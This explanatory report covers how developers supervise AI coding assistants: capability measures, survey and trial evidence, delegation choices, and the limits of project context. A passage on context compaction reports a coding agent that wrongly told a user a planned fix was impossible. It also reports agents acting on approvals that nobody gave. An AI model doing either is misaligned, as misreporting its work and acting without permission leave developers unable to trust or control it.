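# How developers supervise AI coding assistants: time saved, correctness, project context and ethical risk

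## What coding assistants do and how their use is studied

A coding assistant is a tool, built on a large language model, that helps people write, explain, test or change computer code. Most developers now use one. In the yearly survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share was 79 per cent in 2025, up from 44 per cent in 2023 (*Getting ready for 2026 results*, 2026). The assistants make mistakes, some of them hard to spot, so a developer who uses one also has to supervise it. Supervision here means directing the assistant, watching it, and checking and correcting what it produces. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, borrow the idea from older research on aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, whose operators also went from doing the work to overseeing it.

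A large language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. From the text so far (the developer's request, some existing code, and whatever the model has already written), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation. Generating twenty lines of code takes a few hundred repetitions.

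The probabilities come from training. An AI company first adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it can predict a huge body of text well, including public code. Later, the company gives the model problems and strengthens whatever led to solutions that pass an automatic check. This method, called reinforcement learning, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

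Code that a model predicts can look right and still be wrong. For example, it can include a plausible call to a function that does not exist. The only information the model has about a particular project is what was in its training data and what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time.

A suggestion tool proposes code or answers a question, and the developer decides whether to copy the result into the project. In a coding agent, an ordinary program called the scaffold acts on the model's output. When the model outputs a request to open a file or run a command, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the model predicts the next step from there. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the loop hits a limit. An agent can therefore plan, edit several files, run the code, and try again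 after an error with few prompts. The same product may work either way. GitHub Copilot began as a suggestion tool, and one of the 19 developers whom Park and colleagues observed used it as an agent.

### One small change, from request to release

Suppose a donor complains that the donation form on a charity's website rejects the amount "1,000". Someone on the staff writes up the request as an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to fix.

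The site's code sits in a repository, a store that keeps the history of every file. Somewhere in it is the line that turns what the donor typed into a number:

`amount = Decimal(text)`

The `Decimal` function cannot read a comma, so the obvious edit removes commas first:

`amount = Decimal(text.replace(",", ""))`

With a suggestion tool, the developer finds the old line, pastes it into the tool with the complaint, and copies back the new line. An agent can start from the complaint alone, search the repository for the form, and change the file itself.

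The next step is the test, a small piece of code that gives the program a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Here it would input "1,000" and check that the result is 1000. Large projects have thousands of tests, and running them all shows whether an edit has broken something elsewhere. The developer or the agent then makes a commit, which records the edit and its test in the repository's history with a short explanatory message.

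So far the change exists only in a separate copy of the code. A pull request submits it for others to look at before it joins the shared code. It shows the lines removed and added, and usually triggers the tests again on a central server. In review, a second developer reads those lines, asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. Merging adds the change to the shared code. The release gives users the new version, in this case by updating the live site.

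The edit mishandles amounts written with a decimal comma, as is standard in Germany and France. A donor there who types "12,50" means twelve and a half euros, but the new line converts this to 1250. The test still passes because it covers only "1,000". Before the edit, the form rejected such an amount; now it charges a hundred times too much and reports no error. Whether this matters depends on where the charity's donors live, which the edited line doesn't show and which may not be written down anywhere. This is an example of project context, the knowledge of a particular codebase and its purpose that someone needs to change it well. The person who wrote the issue could have supplied it, or the developer or reviewer could have remembered it, before a donor noticed the overcharge on a bank statement.

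### From suggestion tools to agents

GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021 and suggested completions for the line or function at the developer's cursor. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, developers began to describe problems in a chat window and paste the answers into their files. Experimental agents circulated in 2023 and 2024, but the products that made agents routine came in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code in February and OpenAI released its Codex agents in the spring. Stack Overflow found that 31 per cent of respondents used agents in 2025, and 59 per cent did in a smaller survey in April 2026.

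Developers have accordingly handed over more work. In the study by Park and colleagues, each participant brought their own task to a session of about 40 minutes. One fixed faults in how a trading system handled orders, another moved a blog to a different database, and a third built a website that analyses mistakes in chess games.

### What public models can do in late 2026

The best-known measure of how hard a software task these models can finish comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models reach a "time horizon" of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match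 or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

The term needs some care. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. A 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and averages the successful times. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified notation the chance of success P on a task of length t is

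P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the result is one half, so h is the horizon. Anyone who wants better odds has to choose shorter tasks. If b were 1, for example, a model would succeed four times in five only on tasks a quarter as long as h.

GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so many tasks near its horizon were not a coin flip. Supervisors can therefore expect retries to work on some failed tasks but not on others. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

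The people METR timed were new to each task, and METR advises reading a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced colleague, such as someone who has looked after the donation form for years, would need far less than 27 hours for a 27-hour task. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's earlier research found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring covered the quality of the whole result.

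The November update therefore added work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had climbed from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six current models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. OpenAI reported a similar gap on tasks its own staff assign. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentator's analysis, used company data to estimate the size of the gap. At 80 per cent success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google. These ratios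 are rough because they compare extrapolations with horizons for a different mix of tasks, but METR and OpenAI also found gaps in the same direction.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain. Long tasks are expensive to time, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The older set was already giving imprecise results by early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher (Cotra, 2026), puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the trend to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way,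 which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

Increasing task length by the same multiple also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore a much easier jump than going from thirty minutes to five hours. The speed of improvement is thus better established than any single time horizon, and developers cannot use either to predict how an agent will do on a particular codebase.

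### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about real codebases comes from studies of developers at work, and most of it takes one of four forms.

In surveys, developers report what they use, what they hand over and how far they trust the result. No other method reaches so many people or records their reasons. But the answers are self-reports rather than measurements, and respondents select themselves, so developers with no interest in AI, or no time, tend not to respond. The wording of a question also affects the answers. Of the people who told Stack Overflow in 2025 which agents they used, 82 per cent named ChatGPT, so some of them were probably thinking of its chat window rather than an agent. Daily users and people in more executive roles drove the higher figure of April 2026, so part of the apparent jump may reflect who answered.

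In a mining study, researchers analyse existing records in bulk, such as repositories, pull requests or forum posts. These records show what people did rather than what they remember doing, and a study can cover thousands of projects. But it is hard to tell whether a developer or an AI wrote a given piece of code. Some agents open pull requests under their own account or sign their commits as co-author, but developers can switch the signature off, and code pasted from a suggestion tool carries no label. When a study compares AI and human code, the "human" group therefore contains an unknown share of machine output, which tends to shrink any difference between the groups. The labelled code is also skewed toward developers who leave the label on. Commercial code is underrepresented because most of it is private, while most repositories available for mining are public.

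A randomised trial assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without the tool. With enough tasks, this evens out skill, motivation and task difficulty, so any remaining difference in time or quality is due to the tool. This is the strongest design for establishing cause and effect, but it covers only people who agree to take part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a trial METR began in August 2025, a growing number of developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers are the ones who gain most from the tool, the trial underestimates its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and its time records became unreliable for people running several agents at once.

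When researchers cannot assign the tool at random, they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change over the same period among non-adopters. If adopting teams went from 20 merged pull requests a month to 30, and the others from 20 to 26, the estimated effect is (30 − 20) − (26 − 20), or 4 a month. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 10. The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups, such as a busy season. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This may not hold, because a company that is hiring fast or rushing to launch a product may adopt early and merge more code without the one causing the other. Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before adoption. This check supports the assumption but cannot rule out something else that changed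 at the same time as adoption. The method also needs non-adopters, who are becoming scarce.

### Why the date of a study matters

METR's first trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20 per cent, using data from February to June 2025. Claude Code was new when the trial began, and the leading models had time horizons of one to two hours. By November 2026 the horizon had grown more than tenfold. The way developers worked had also changed, and a developer who runs three agents side by side spends time differently from one who waits for a single answer in a chat window.

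Newer tools have not necessarily improved on every early result. A better model makes fewer errors per line, but an agent also delivers far more lines to read, and the errors that its own tests miss may be harder to find. Results that depend mainly on the model, such as how often its code fails a test, probably become outdated sooner than those that depend on people, such as how long a reviewer needs to understand an unfamiliar change. Because publication takes time, a paper that appears in late 2026 may describe tools that its participants have already stopped using.

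## Deciding what to hand over

Developers who use a coding assistant must choose which tasks to give it and how closely to check each result. These choices are linked, because a task that takes longer to explain and check than to do is not worth handing over. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked when they prefer to work without one. The most common answer was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier (59 per cent). About half (51 per cent) keep a task when they want to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38 per cent do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself.

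### How developers use suggested code

Most developers who get code from a suggestion tool treat it as a draft. In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided*, Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) asked software professionals how they use large language models for coding. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and kept 131 of the 297 responses after removing people who did not finish or who failed the screening questions. The respondents came from 14 countries, and the largest groups worked in the United States (36 per cent), South Africa (15 per cent) and the United Kingdom (15 per cent). They had used ChatGPT (88 per cent), GitHub Copilot (57 per cent), Google's Bard or Gemini (41 per cent) and Claude (29 per cent), so most answers probably describe suggestion tools rather than agents.

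Of these respondents, 83 per cent use generated code as a reference and modify it. About 66 per cent ask for an explanation before implementing anything, and 55 per cent brainstorm with the tool but write the code themselves. Only 36 per cent paste generated code directly, often for simple or repetitive tasks. The figures add up to 240 per cent, so respondents reported 2.4 of these habits on average. Many who paste code therefore also modify it or ask for explanations at other times.

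Santos and colleagues also asked whether respondents would be comfortable using generated code in production (the live systems that customers or staff depend on) if no person had validated it. A small majority, 53 per cent, said no, 21 per cent said yes for non-critical tasks only, and 26 per cent said yes. That last share is large, but the question was about comfort, and someone may be comfortable with a practice that their employer forbids.

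The benefits respondents mentioned most were higher productivity, help with debugging, and a better understanding of unfamiliar code. They also listed documentation, faster learning, less mental effort, test writing, prototyping, and translation between programming languages. Their main concerns were that the tools lose context, handle complex logic poorly, and produce buggy or insecure code. Some worried about invented answers, inefficient or biased code, legal and ethical problems, computing costs, and their own over-reliance and weaker critical thinking.

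These results are preliminary. ChatGPT first sorted the open answers, two researchers then reviewed and corrected the sorting, and the paper gives no counts for individual benefits or concerns. It also gives conflicting figures for respondents with one to five years of experience: 39 per cent in the text and 54 per cent in the participant table. The table is the safer source because its categories add up to exactly 131 people. In the table, 58 per cent had no more than five years of experience, so the survey is less informative about senior developers.

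### Trust in output that is easy to check

The yearly survey by Stack Overflow (2026), published in October, reached far more people, with 30,903 responses. Of the 14,304 respondents who said how much they trust the output of AI tools and agents in their work, the largest group, 48.0 per cent, trust it when they can easily verify it. Another 16.3 per cent trust it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, and an equal share trust it only for low-risk tasks. A further 6.6 per cent trust it for many tasks, including important decisions, while 12.3 per cent do not trust it for most work tasks.

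Respondents could choose only one answer, even if several applied to them. A developer who gives an assistant only low-risk work and checks all of it would have had to choose between two accurate answers. The 48 per cent is therefore an undercount of the people for whom checking matters.

Stack Overflow combined the first four groups and announced that more than 87 per cent of respondents had "some level of trust", up from 31 per cent a year earlier. The rise does not show a trend, because the answer options changed. Stack Overflow (2025) had asked how far respondents trusted the *accuracy* of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust. Of the respondents, 3.1 per cent highly trusted it, 29.6 per cent somewhat trusted it, 26.1 per cent somewhat distrusted it and 19.6 per cent highly distrusted it. The rest presumably chose a neutral answer.

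Comparing the 2025 and 2026 answers does not show whether developers changed their minds about trusting AI, because the answer options changed. A developer who somewhat distrusts AI and therefore checks everything it produces counted as distrustful in 2025. In 2026 the same person, with the same opinion, could choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and count as trusting. The trend also depends on how the 2026 answers are grouped. If only those who trust AI for many tasks count as trusting, the share falls from 33 per cent to 23 per cent instead of rising.

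The starting figure of 31 per cent is doubtful too, since the two answers that express trust add up to 33 per cent in 2025. A press release from Stack Overflow (2025) gives 31 per cent as the share who *distrusted* the accuracy of AI in 2024, a share that later rose to 46 per cent.

The people who answered may also differ between the two years. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. The 2026 survey also dropped the question that identified professional developers. The trust results are more useful as a picture of a single year, in which most respondents said they would trust AI only if its work was easy to check, the risk was low, or they kept important decisions for themselves.

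### Which tasks developers give to agents

Respondents who develop with AI mostly use it to generate code in areas they know (67 per cent) and to debug (61 per cent), according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Only 20 per cent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

In 2025, Stack Overflow reported that 76 per cent of respondents did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring, and 69 per cent did not plan to use it for project planning. Those percentages include only respondents who had ruled out AI for at least one task. When recalculated from the published counts to include everyone who rated each task, the shares are about 65 per cent for deployment and 59 per cent for planning, compared with 24 per cent for writing code. The tasks stay in the same order, but fewer developers resist using AI for them than the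 headline figures suggest.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, looked at agents in more detail. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers at work and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years in the profession. They asked the survey respondents open-ended questions about which tasks they would do with and without an agent, then counted how many called each kind of task suitable or unsuitable.

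| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Boilerplate (routine code with little variation) | 25 | 0 |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning and architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Working with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
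| Business logic and domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |

Business logic means the rules of a particular organisation, such as which customers get a refund. The numbers are counts of mentions, so a low total means few people brought up a task, not that few use agents for it. Huang and colleagues recruited the 99 respondents from GitHub users who had shown an interest in AI projects, and they rated their enjoyment of working with agents 5.1 out of 6. The "unsuitable" column is more telling because its doubts come largely from people who like the tools. Only 5 respondents thought an agent could produce finished code in one attempt without changes or checks, and 23 thought it could not.

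Developers disagreed about handing planning to agents partly because they meant different things by "planning". Many who would not let an agent choose an architecture still used one to brainstorm or to look for blind spots in their own plan. One of the 13 observed developers, for example, asked the agent to challenge and double-check his proposal.

Agents have improved since those answers, and the verdict on complex tasks is probably the most outdated. A newer survey shows some change. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked who should do each of 19 kinds of task, on a scale from the human alone to the agent alone. Their 171 agent users answered in August and September 2026. They recruited respondents through personal contacts and LinkedIn, and well over half of all respondents worked in Germany.

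Most of these users have the agent build throwaway prototypes (84 per cent), do mechanical clean-up of code (78 per cent), trace how existing code works (70 per cent), and write code and run it through automated tests (66 per cent). Most leave it to people to make the final decision that a change is ready to ship (86 per cent), define what a task must achieve (83 per cent), and choose what counts as evidence that it works (73 per cent). They are split on who should review a change for gaps and risks, with 36 per cent preferring a person, 36 per cent the agent, and 28 per cent both about equally.

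Ververs and colleagues compared these answers with the 2025 writings of four well-known programmers who had adopted agents early. Those four split large jobs into reviewable pieces and decided which information the agent needed themselves. The 2026 users share both tasks with the agent. People still give final approval, and almost all respondents hold developers accountable for an agent's mistakes.

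The size of the tasks developers delegate varies with the setting. When working on large companies' production software, participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually delegated only small, well-bounded tasks that an agent could finish in about a minute.

### Two developers, two decisions

Developers do not agree on how much freedom an agent should have, even for the same work. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers then placed 1,535 answers about individual tasks on a five-step scale:

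1. AI has no part in the task.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, which takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto the result.
5. AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

Three language models sorted the answers by fixed rules, and researchers who re-coded a sample by hand agreed closely with them. In 74 per cent of answers, the developer accepted step 3 at most, while 10 per cent went up to step 4 and 16 per cent to step 5. The answers describe what developers want in the near future, so they do not show how much freedom developers give their tools today.

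The odds that developers would accept a higher step varied with the kind of work. Choudhuri and colleagues compared each kind with ordinary development work, such as coding and fixing bugs. The odds were 0.42 times as high for design and planning, 0.33 times as high for mentoring, communication, learning and similar work, and 1.67 times as high for testing, code review and security. Testing and review already consist of checking, which may make an AI mistake seem less serious. Several developers described planning as the opposite case, because a mistake in a plan can derail a whole project.

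Feelings about a task also mattered. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI do the work rather than just advise. Those who saw a task as part of their professional identity were less willing to let AI make the decisions, and some said they enjoy coding. Developers who found a task mentally demanding were more willing to hand over its decisions. This last result is a reason for caution, because a task that is tiring to do may also be tiring to check, and at step 4 checking is optional.

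Still, how independently developers let an agent work varies far more from developer to developer than from task to task. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 agent users to rate this independence for 11 activities. High independence was most common for testing (53 per cent) and least common for planning (34 per cent). But differences between activities accounted for only 2.1 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent. Neither accounted for the remaining 70 per cent, some of which is noise.

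The Microsoft data are consistent with this. The kind of work, the four attitudes to the task that Choudhuri and colleagues measured, and the developer's experience and temperament together explain about 7 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy developers accept. Adding the remaining differences between individuals raises the figure to 49 per cent. In both studies, the developers most likely differed in how hard and how risky their tasks were, which would explain part of the gap between them. Habit probably explains part of it too, so two members of one team may give very different freedom to agents working on the same code. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions rather than leave them to each person.

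### Two questions to ask about a task

A team that wants a common rule can base it on how easily someone can check the result and how serious a mistake would be. Both criteria appear in the Stack Overflow survey, as the answers "easily verify" and "low-risk". Developers in the study by Ververs and colleagues said they hand a task over completely when the goal is clear and they can readily test the result. None of these surveys measured whether developers who decide this way release fewer faults, so the rule rests on professional opinion and simple arithmetic.

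The arithmetic compares the effort of delegating with the effort of doing the work by hand. Delegation pays when

i + c + r × L < w

where w is the time the task would take by hand, i is the time spent on instructions, and c is the time spent on checking and correcting. L is the cost of a serious fault that nobody notices before release, expressed in hours of work. The extra risk r is how much more likely such a fault is than if the developer had done the task alone.

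Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, or 45 minutes to delegate, including instructions and checking. Suppose also that delegating adds one percentage point to the risk of an unnoticed fault. If such a fault would take ten hours to fix, the extra risk adds an expected 0.1 hours, so delegating takes 0.85 hours in total, well under the three hours by hand. If the fault would take a thousand hours to fix, the extra risk adds ten hours, and delegating takes 10.75 hours. In that case, a more thorough check that takes an extra hour but cuts the added risk to a tenth of a percentage point would bring the total down to 2.75 hours, slightly less than the time by hand.

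Nobody can know these numbers precisely, but the formula shows how the two questions interact. A quick check is enough when a mistake would do little harm, even if the check misses things, but when a mistake would do serious harm, whether to delegate at all depends on how good the check is. Better models lower r but not L, so more tasks will qualify over time. Four tasks from the earlier charity website example show how the rule works.

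The staff want to see three possible layouts for the events page. They can judge the layouts by looking at them, and will throw at least two away. An agent can do the whole job, and nobody needs to read the code unless the charity decides to keep it. If a prototype is going live, the charity needs to decide again what to hand over.

Next, the charity has to move 40,000 donor records to a new database. A mistake could lose people's details or payment history, but it is straightforward to check that the number of records and each donor's total are the same before and after. An agent can write the program that moves the data. The developer should read it, run it on a copy, compare the totals, and make a backup before starting the real move. One participant observed by Huang and colleagues had used agents for a similar task, rebuilding an existing application on a different framework, and reported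 no bugs afterwards. The researchers suspect that the existing code and the new framework's popularity helped.

The third task is to explain the old mailing-list code to a developer who is about to change it. Checking the explanation fully would mean reading all the code, which is the work the developer hoped to avoid. A wrong explanation would probably waste an hour or two, if the later change gets its own tests. So it makes sense to ask the assistant, use its answer as a starting point, and check only the parts that the change depends on.

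The last task is writing the rules that decide which donations qualify for tax relief. The code may be short, but judging it takes knowledge of tax law and of the charity's own arrangements, and an error might stay hidden until an audit. A person should decide these rules. The assistant can still do part of the job if the charity's finance officer first writes down, say, twenty real cases with the correct answer for each, which makes the code much easier to check. The finance officer still has to think of the unusual cases, because ordinary ones would not reveal mistakes in how the code handles unusual donations.

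How easy it is to check an agent's work also depends on who checks it. Of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues watched, nine were working in their own field and reviewed every change the agent made. Three were working on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead the implementation. These three did not necessarily read the code, and relied more on watching the agent's decisions and trying out the program. A task can therefore be safe for one team member to delegate but not for another.

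Developers probably misapply the rule most often by overestimating how well they can check a task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 per cent found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and two thirds of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". The faulty edit to the donation form passed its test because the test didn't cover decimal commas. A developer new to a codebase is better off treating a task as hard to check until someone who knows the project has listed the cases the check must cover.

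## Giving the assistant the project context it lacks

In the donation form example, nothing the assistant had read mentioned donors in Germany or France. Developers often complain about such gaps, which Santos and colleagues call "limited context awareness". The phrase covers three problems. The first is unread code, where the answer is in the repository but does not fit in the context window, or the agent never opens the right file. The second is lost instructions, which the developer gave earlier in the session but which have since dropped out of the window or lost their effect. The third is knowledge that nobody has written down, which may be a past decision, a rule that everyone on the team follows, or what the users need.

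### How an agent fills its context window

A session starts with an almost empty context window. The scaffold adds the maker's instructions, a description of each tool, and the project's context file. Developers keep this file with the code to give agents standing instructions. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, while Codex looks for AGENTS.md, which many other agents also recognise.

Information can go missing even at this stage, because agents differ in which files they load. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, Codex combines every AGENTS.md from the project's top folder down to the folder where it is working. OpenCode, an open-source agent, uses only the first file name it finds, and loads files from subfolders once it reads something beneath them. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, had to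 add a pointer to CLAUDE.md because Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md by default. A team that uses several agents should check that each one receives the rules.

Next, the agent looks for the code it needs, which is usually too much to load at once. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) ran a small downloadable model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a window of 176,128 tokens. The model can handle 524,288 tokens, but the set-up that fitted this larger window onto their graphics card ran about 1.84 times slower. Google's hosted models reached a million tokens in 2024. A line of code takes roughly ten tokens, so these three windows hold about 18,000, 52,000 and 100,000 lines.

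Many codebases are larger than that. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built 138 test tasks from 12 fairly obscure Python projects. The codebases averaged 3,337 files per task, or more than three million tokens at 1,000 tokens a file.

Agents therefore search the repository, combining text search with file reads, prebuilt indexes and repository maps, as *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) describes. A text search returns every line that contains a given word. The agent opens some of the matching files, then searches again using what it has learned. Each round can miss relevant code because the search skips code that uses different words, the scaffold may cut long results short, and the agent leaves many matches unopened. The file it needs next may also look nothing like the request, so *Agent Retrieval Bench* scores search methods on whether they find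 the files a task requires rather than the most similar text.

In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents opened or edited at least one of the files changed by the human solution in 97 per cent of cases. This measure is lenient because one such file is enough, and files that a developer would read but not change do not count. *ContextBench* (2026) uses a stricter method, comparing the code an agent inspected with the code people judged necessary, down to single lines.

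### A helper function that the agent never opened

Suppose the charity's website is part of a larger system that sister charities in a dozen countries share. The system has 3,000 files and three million tokens of code. The agent's context window holds 500,000 tokens, and the scaffold shortens the session when it reaches 400,000. Instructions and tool descriptions take up 20,000, which leaves 380,000 for code, command output and the agent's own text. Even if code filled all of that space, only about an eighth of the codebase would fit.

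A developer asks a coding agent for a page where staff can record cash donations, and mentions that amounts may contain a decimal comma. The system already has a function, `read_money(text, country)`, that reads amounts in each country's number format. The agent searches for `parse_amount` and finds nothing. It then searches for `Decimal(`, gets matches in 45 files, and opens six of them. `read_money` is in one of the other 39, so the agent misses it and writes its own function, which treats a comma followed by exactly three digits as a thousands separator and any other comma as a decimal mark. The agent tests that "1,000" becomes 1000 and "12,50" becomes 12.5, and both tests pass. But when a German colleague types "1.000", meaning a thousand euros, the page records a donation of one euro.

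The pull request looks tidy, with a new page, a short function and passing tests. It doesn't show `read_money`, because the agent neither called nor changed that function. A reviewer who knows the older function will spot the duplicate at once. Any other reviewer needs a hint, such as a general-purpose function in a folder meant for a single page, and then has to search the codebase for other code that converts amounts. If the duplicate gets through review, the next developer who corrects `read_money` will probably leave the copy unchanged.

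The costs in this table assume a price of three dollars for every million tokens the model reads. The times are rough guesses.

| Remedy | Cost | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Name `read_money` in the request | A minute of the developer's time | The developer may not know it exists |
| Tell the agent to look for an existing function first | 39,000 tokens to open the other 39 files, or 12 cents | The search words may not match |
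| Mention `read_money` in the context file | About 30 tokens in every session, plus upkeep | Nobody can list every function |
| Load a list of all functions | 180,000 tokens at 60 per file, or 54 cents, and almost half the free space | A name may not reveal what a function does |
| Use a window that holds the whole codebase | Three million tokens, or nine dollars for one reading | The agent may still overlook one function among thousands |
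| Find the duplicate in review | Perhaps 15 minutes, plus the time to redo the work | The reviewer has to know about the function or search for it |

Real bills would be higher because the scaffold resends the whole context window to the model at every step, though repeated text is usually discounted. But a wider search still costs much less than 15 minutes of a reviewer's time, so requesting one by default makes sense. Adding a line to the context file is worthwhile once the assistant has duplicated the same function twice.

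### What gets lost in a long session

A coding assistant can become less likely to follow an instruction even while the instruction is still in its context window. McMillan tested this by telling Claude Code, in a context file, to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. In 1,650 sessions on two codebases, the odds that a function had the comment fell by about 5.6 per cent with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that followed the instruction 95 per cent of the time at first would follow it about 91 per cent of the time after ten more functions.

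Much of the decline came within the first three or four functions. It appeared in two of the three longer tasks, and McMillan noticed it only while analysing the data. The main experiment compared ways of writing the file. Files of 25 and 500 lines worked about equally well, and McMillan found no detectable effect from the instruction's position, from splitting the content across several files, or from a contradictory instruction in another file. The study was large enough to detect big differences but could have missed small ones. A one-line comment is also easy to write, so these results may not hold for rules that require judgement.

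Instructions can also drop out of the context window. When a session nears the window's limit, the scaffold replaces the older part with something shorter (compaction). According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another study of agents' source code, Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all have a model write a summary once the session reaches a set number of tokens. OpenCode deletes old command output before summarizing. Only Gemini CLI checks the summary.

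The model has to summarize the conversation before anyone knows which details the next steps will need. Each later summary builds on the previous one, so repeated compaction can only discard more, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. The agent can always reopen the code files, so the details most at risk are those that exist only in the conversation, such as a developer's corrections, rejected options, and the reasons for a choice.

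Woolford and Suzuki found a real session in which this happened. A user asked why text copied from a terminal contained stray line breaks, and wanted a fix. The agent decided to intercept the program's own copy function, but compaction occurred before it had written any code. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that intercepting the copy function was impossible.

The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction, changing only the compaction method. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. It did so in 13 of 35 runs with the default summary, 12 of 35 with a popular extension that keeps a shortened record, and 24 of 35 with the researchers' own method. Their method keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text word for word, and lets the agent search the full history.

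The default summaries usually turned the agent's open question into a negative finding, which the agent later treated as something it had established. Woolford and Suzuki chose this single case because a plan had been lost, so it does not show how often compaction does such damage. Their review of other research suggests that summaries omit rules about how to work, or what not to do, far more often than descriptions of what to build. Some summaries include approvals that nobody gave, and agents have acted on them.

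Developers can reduce these losses by writing decisions to a file, repeating any prohibitions after a compaction, and compacting between stages of the work rather than in the middle of one. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a way to train a model to choose when to compact, while keeping the original task description unchanged.

### What developers write in context files

An agent gets developers' unwritten knowledge of a project only if somebody writes it down. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that much of what developers know about a program is in their heads, and newcomers pick it up over weeks of reading code and talking to colleagues. Ghimire and Damian (2026) note in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* that an agent begins every session without that experience. Developers usually supply this knowledge in context files, and Park and colleagues identify updating such shared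 instructions as one of the stages of supervision.

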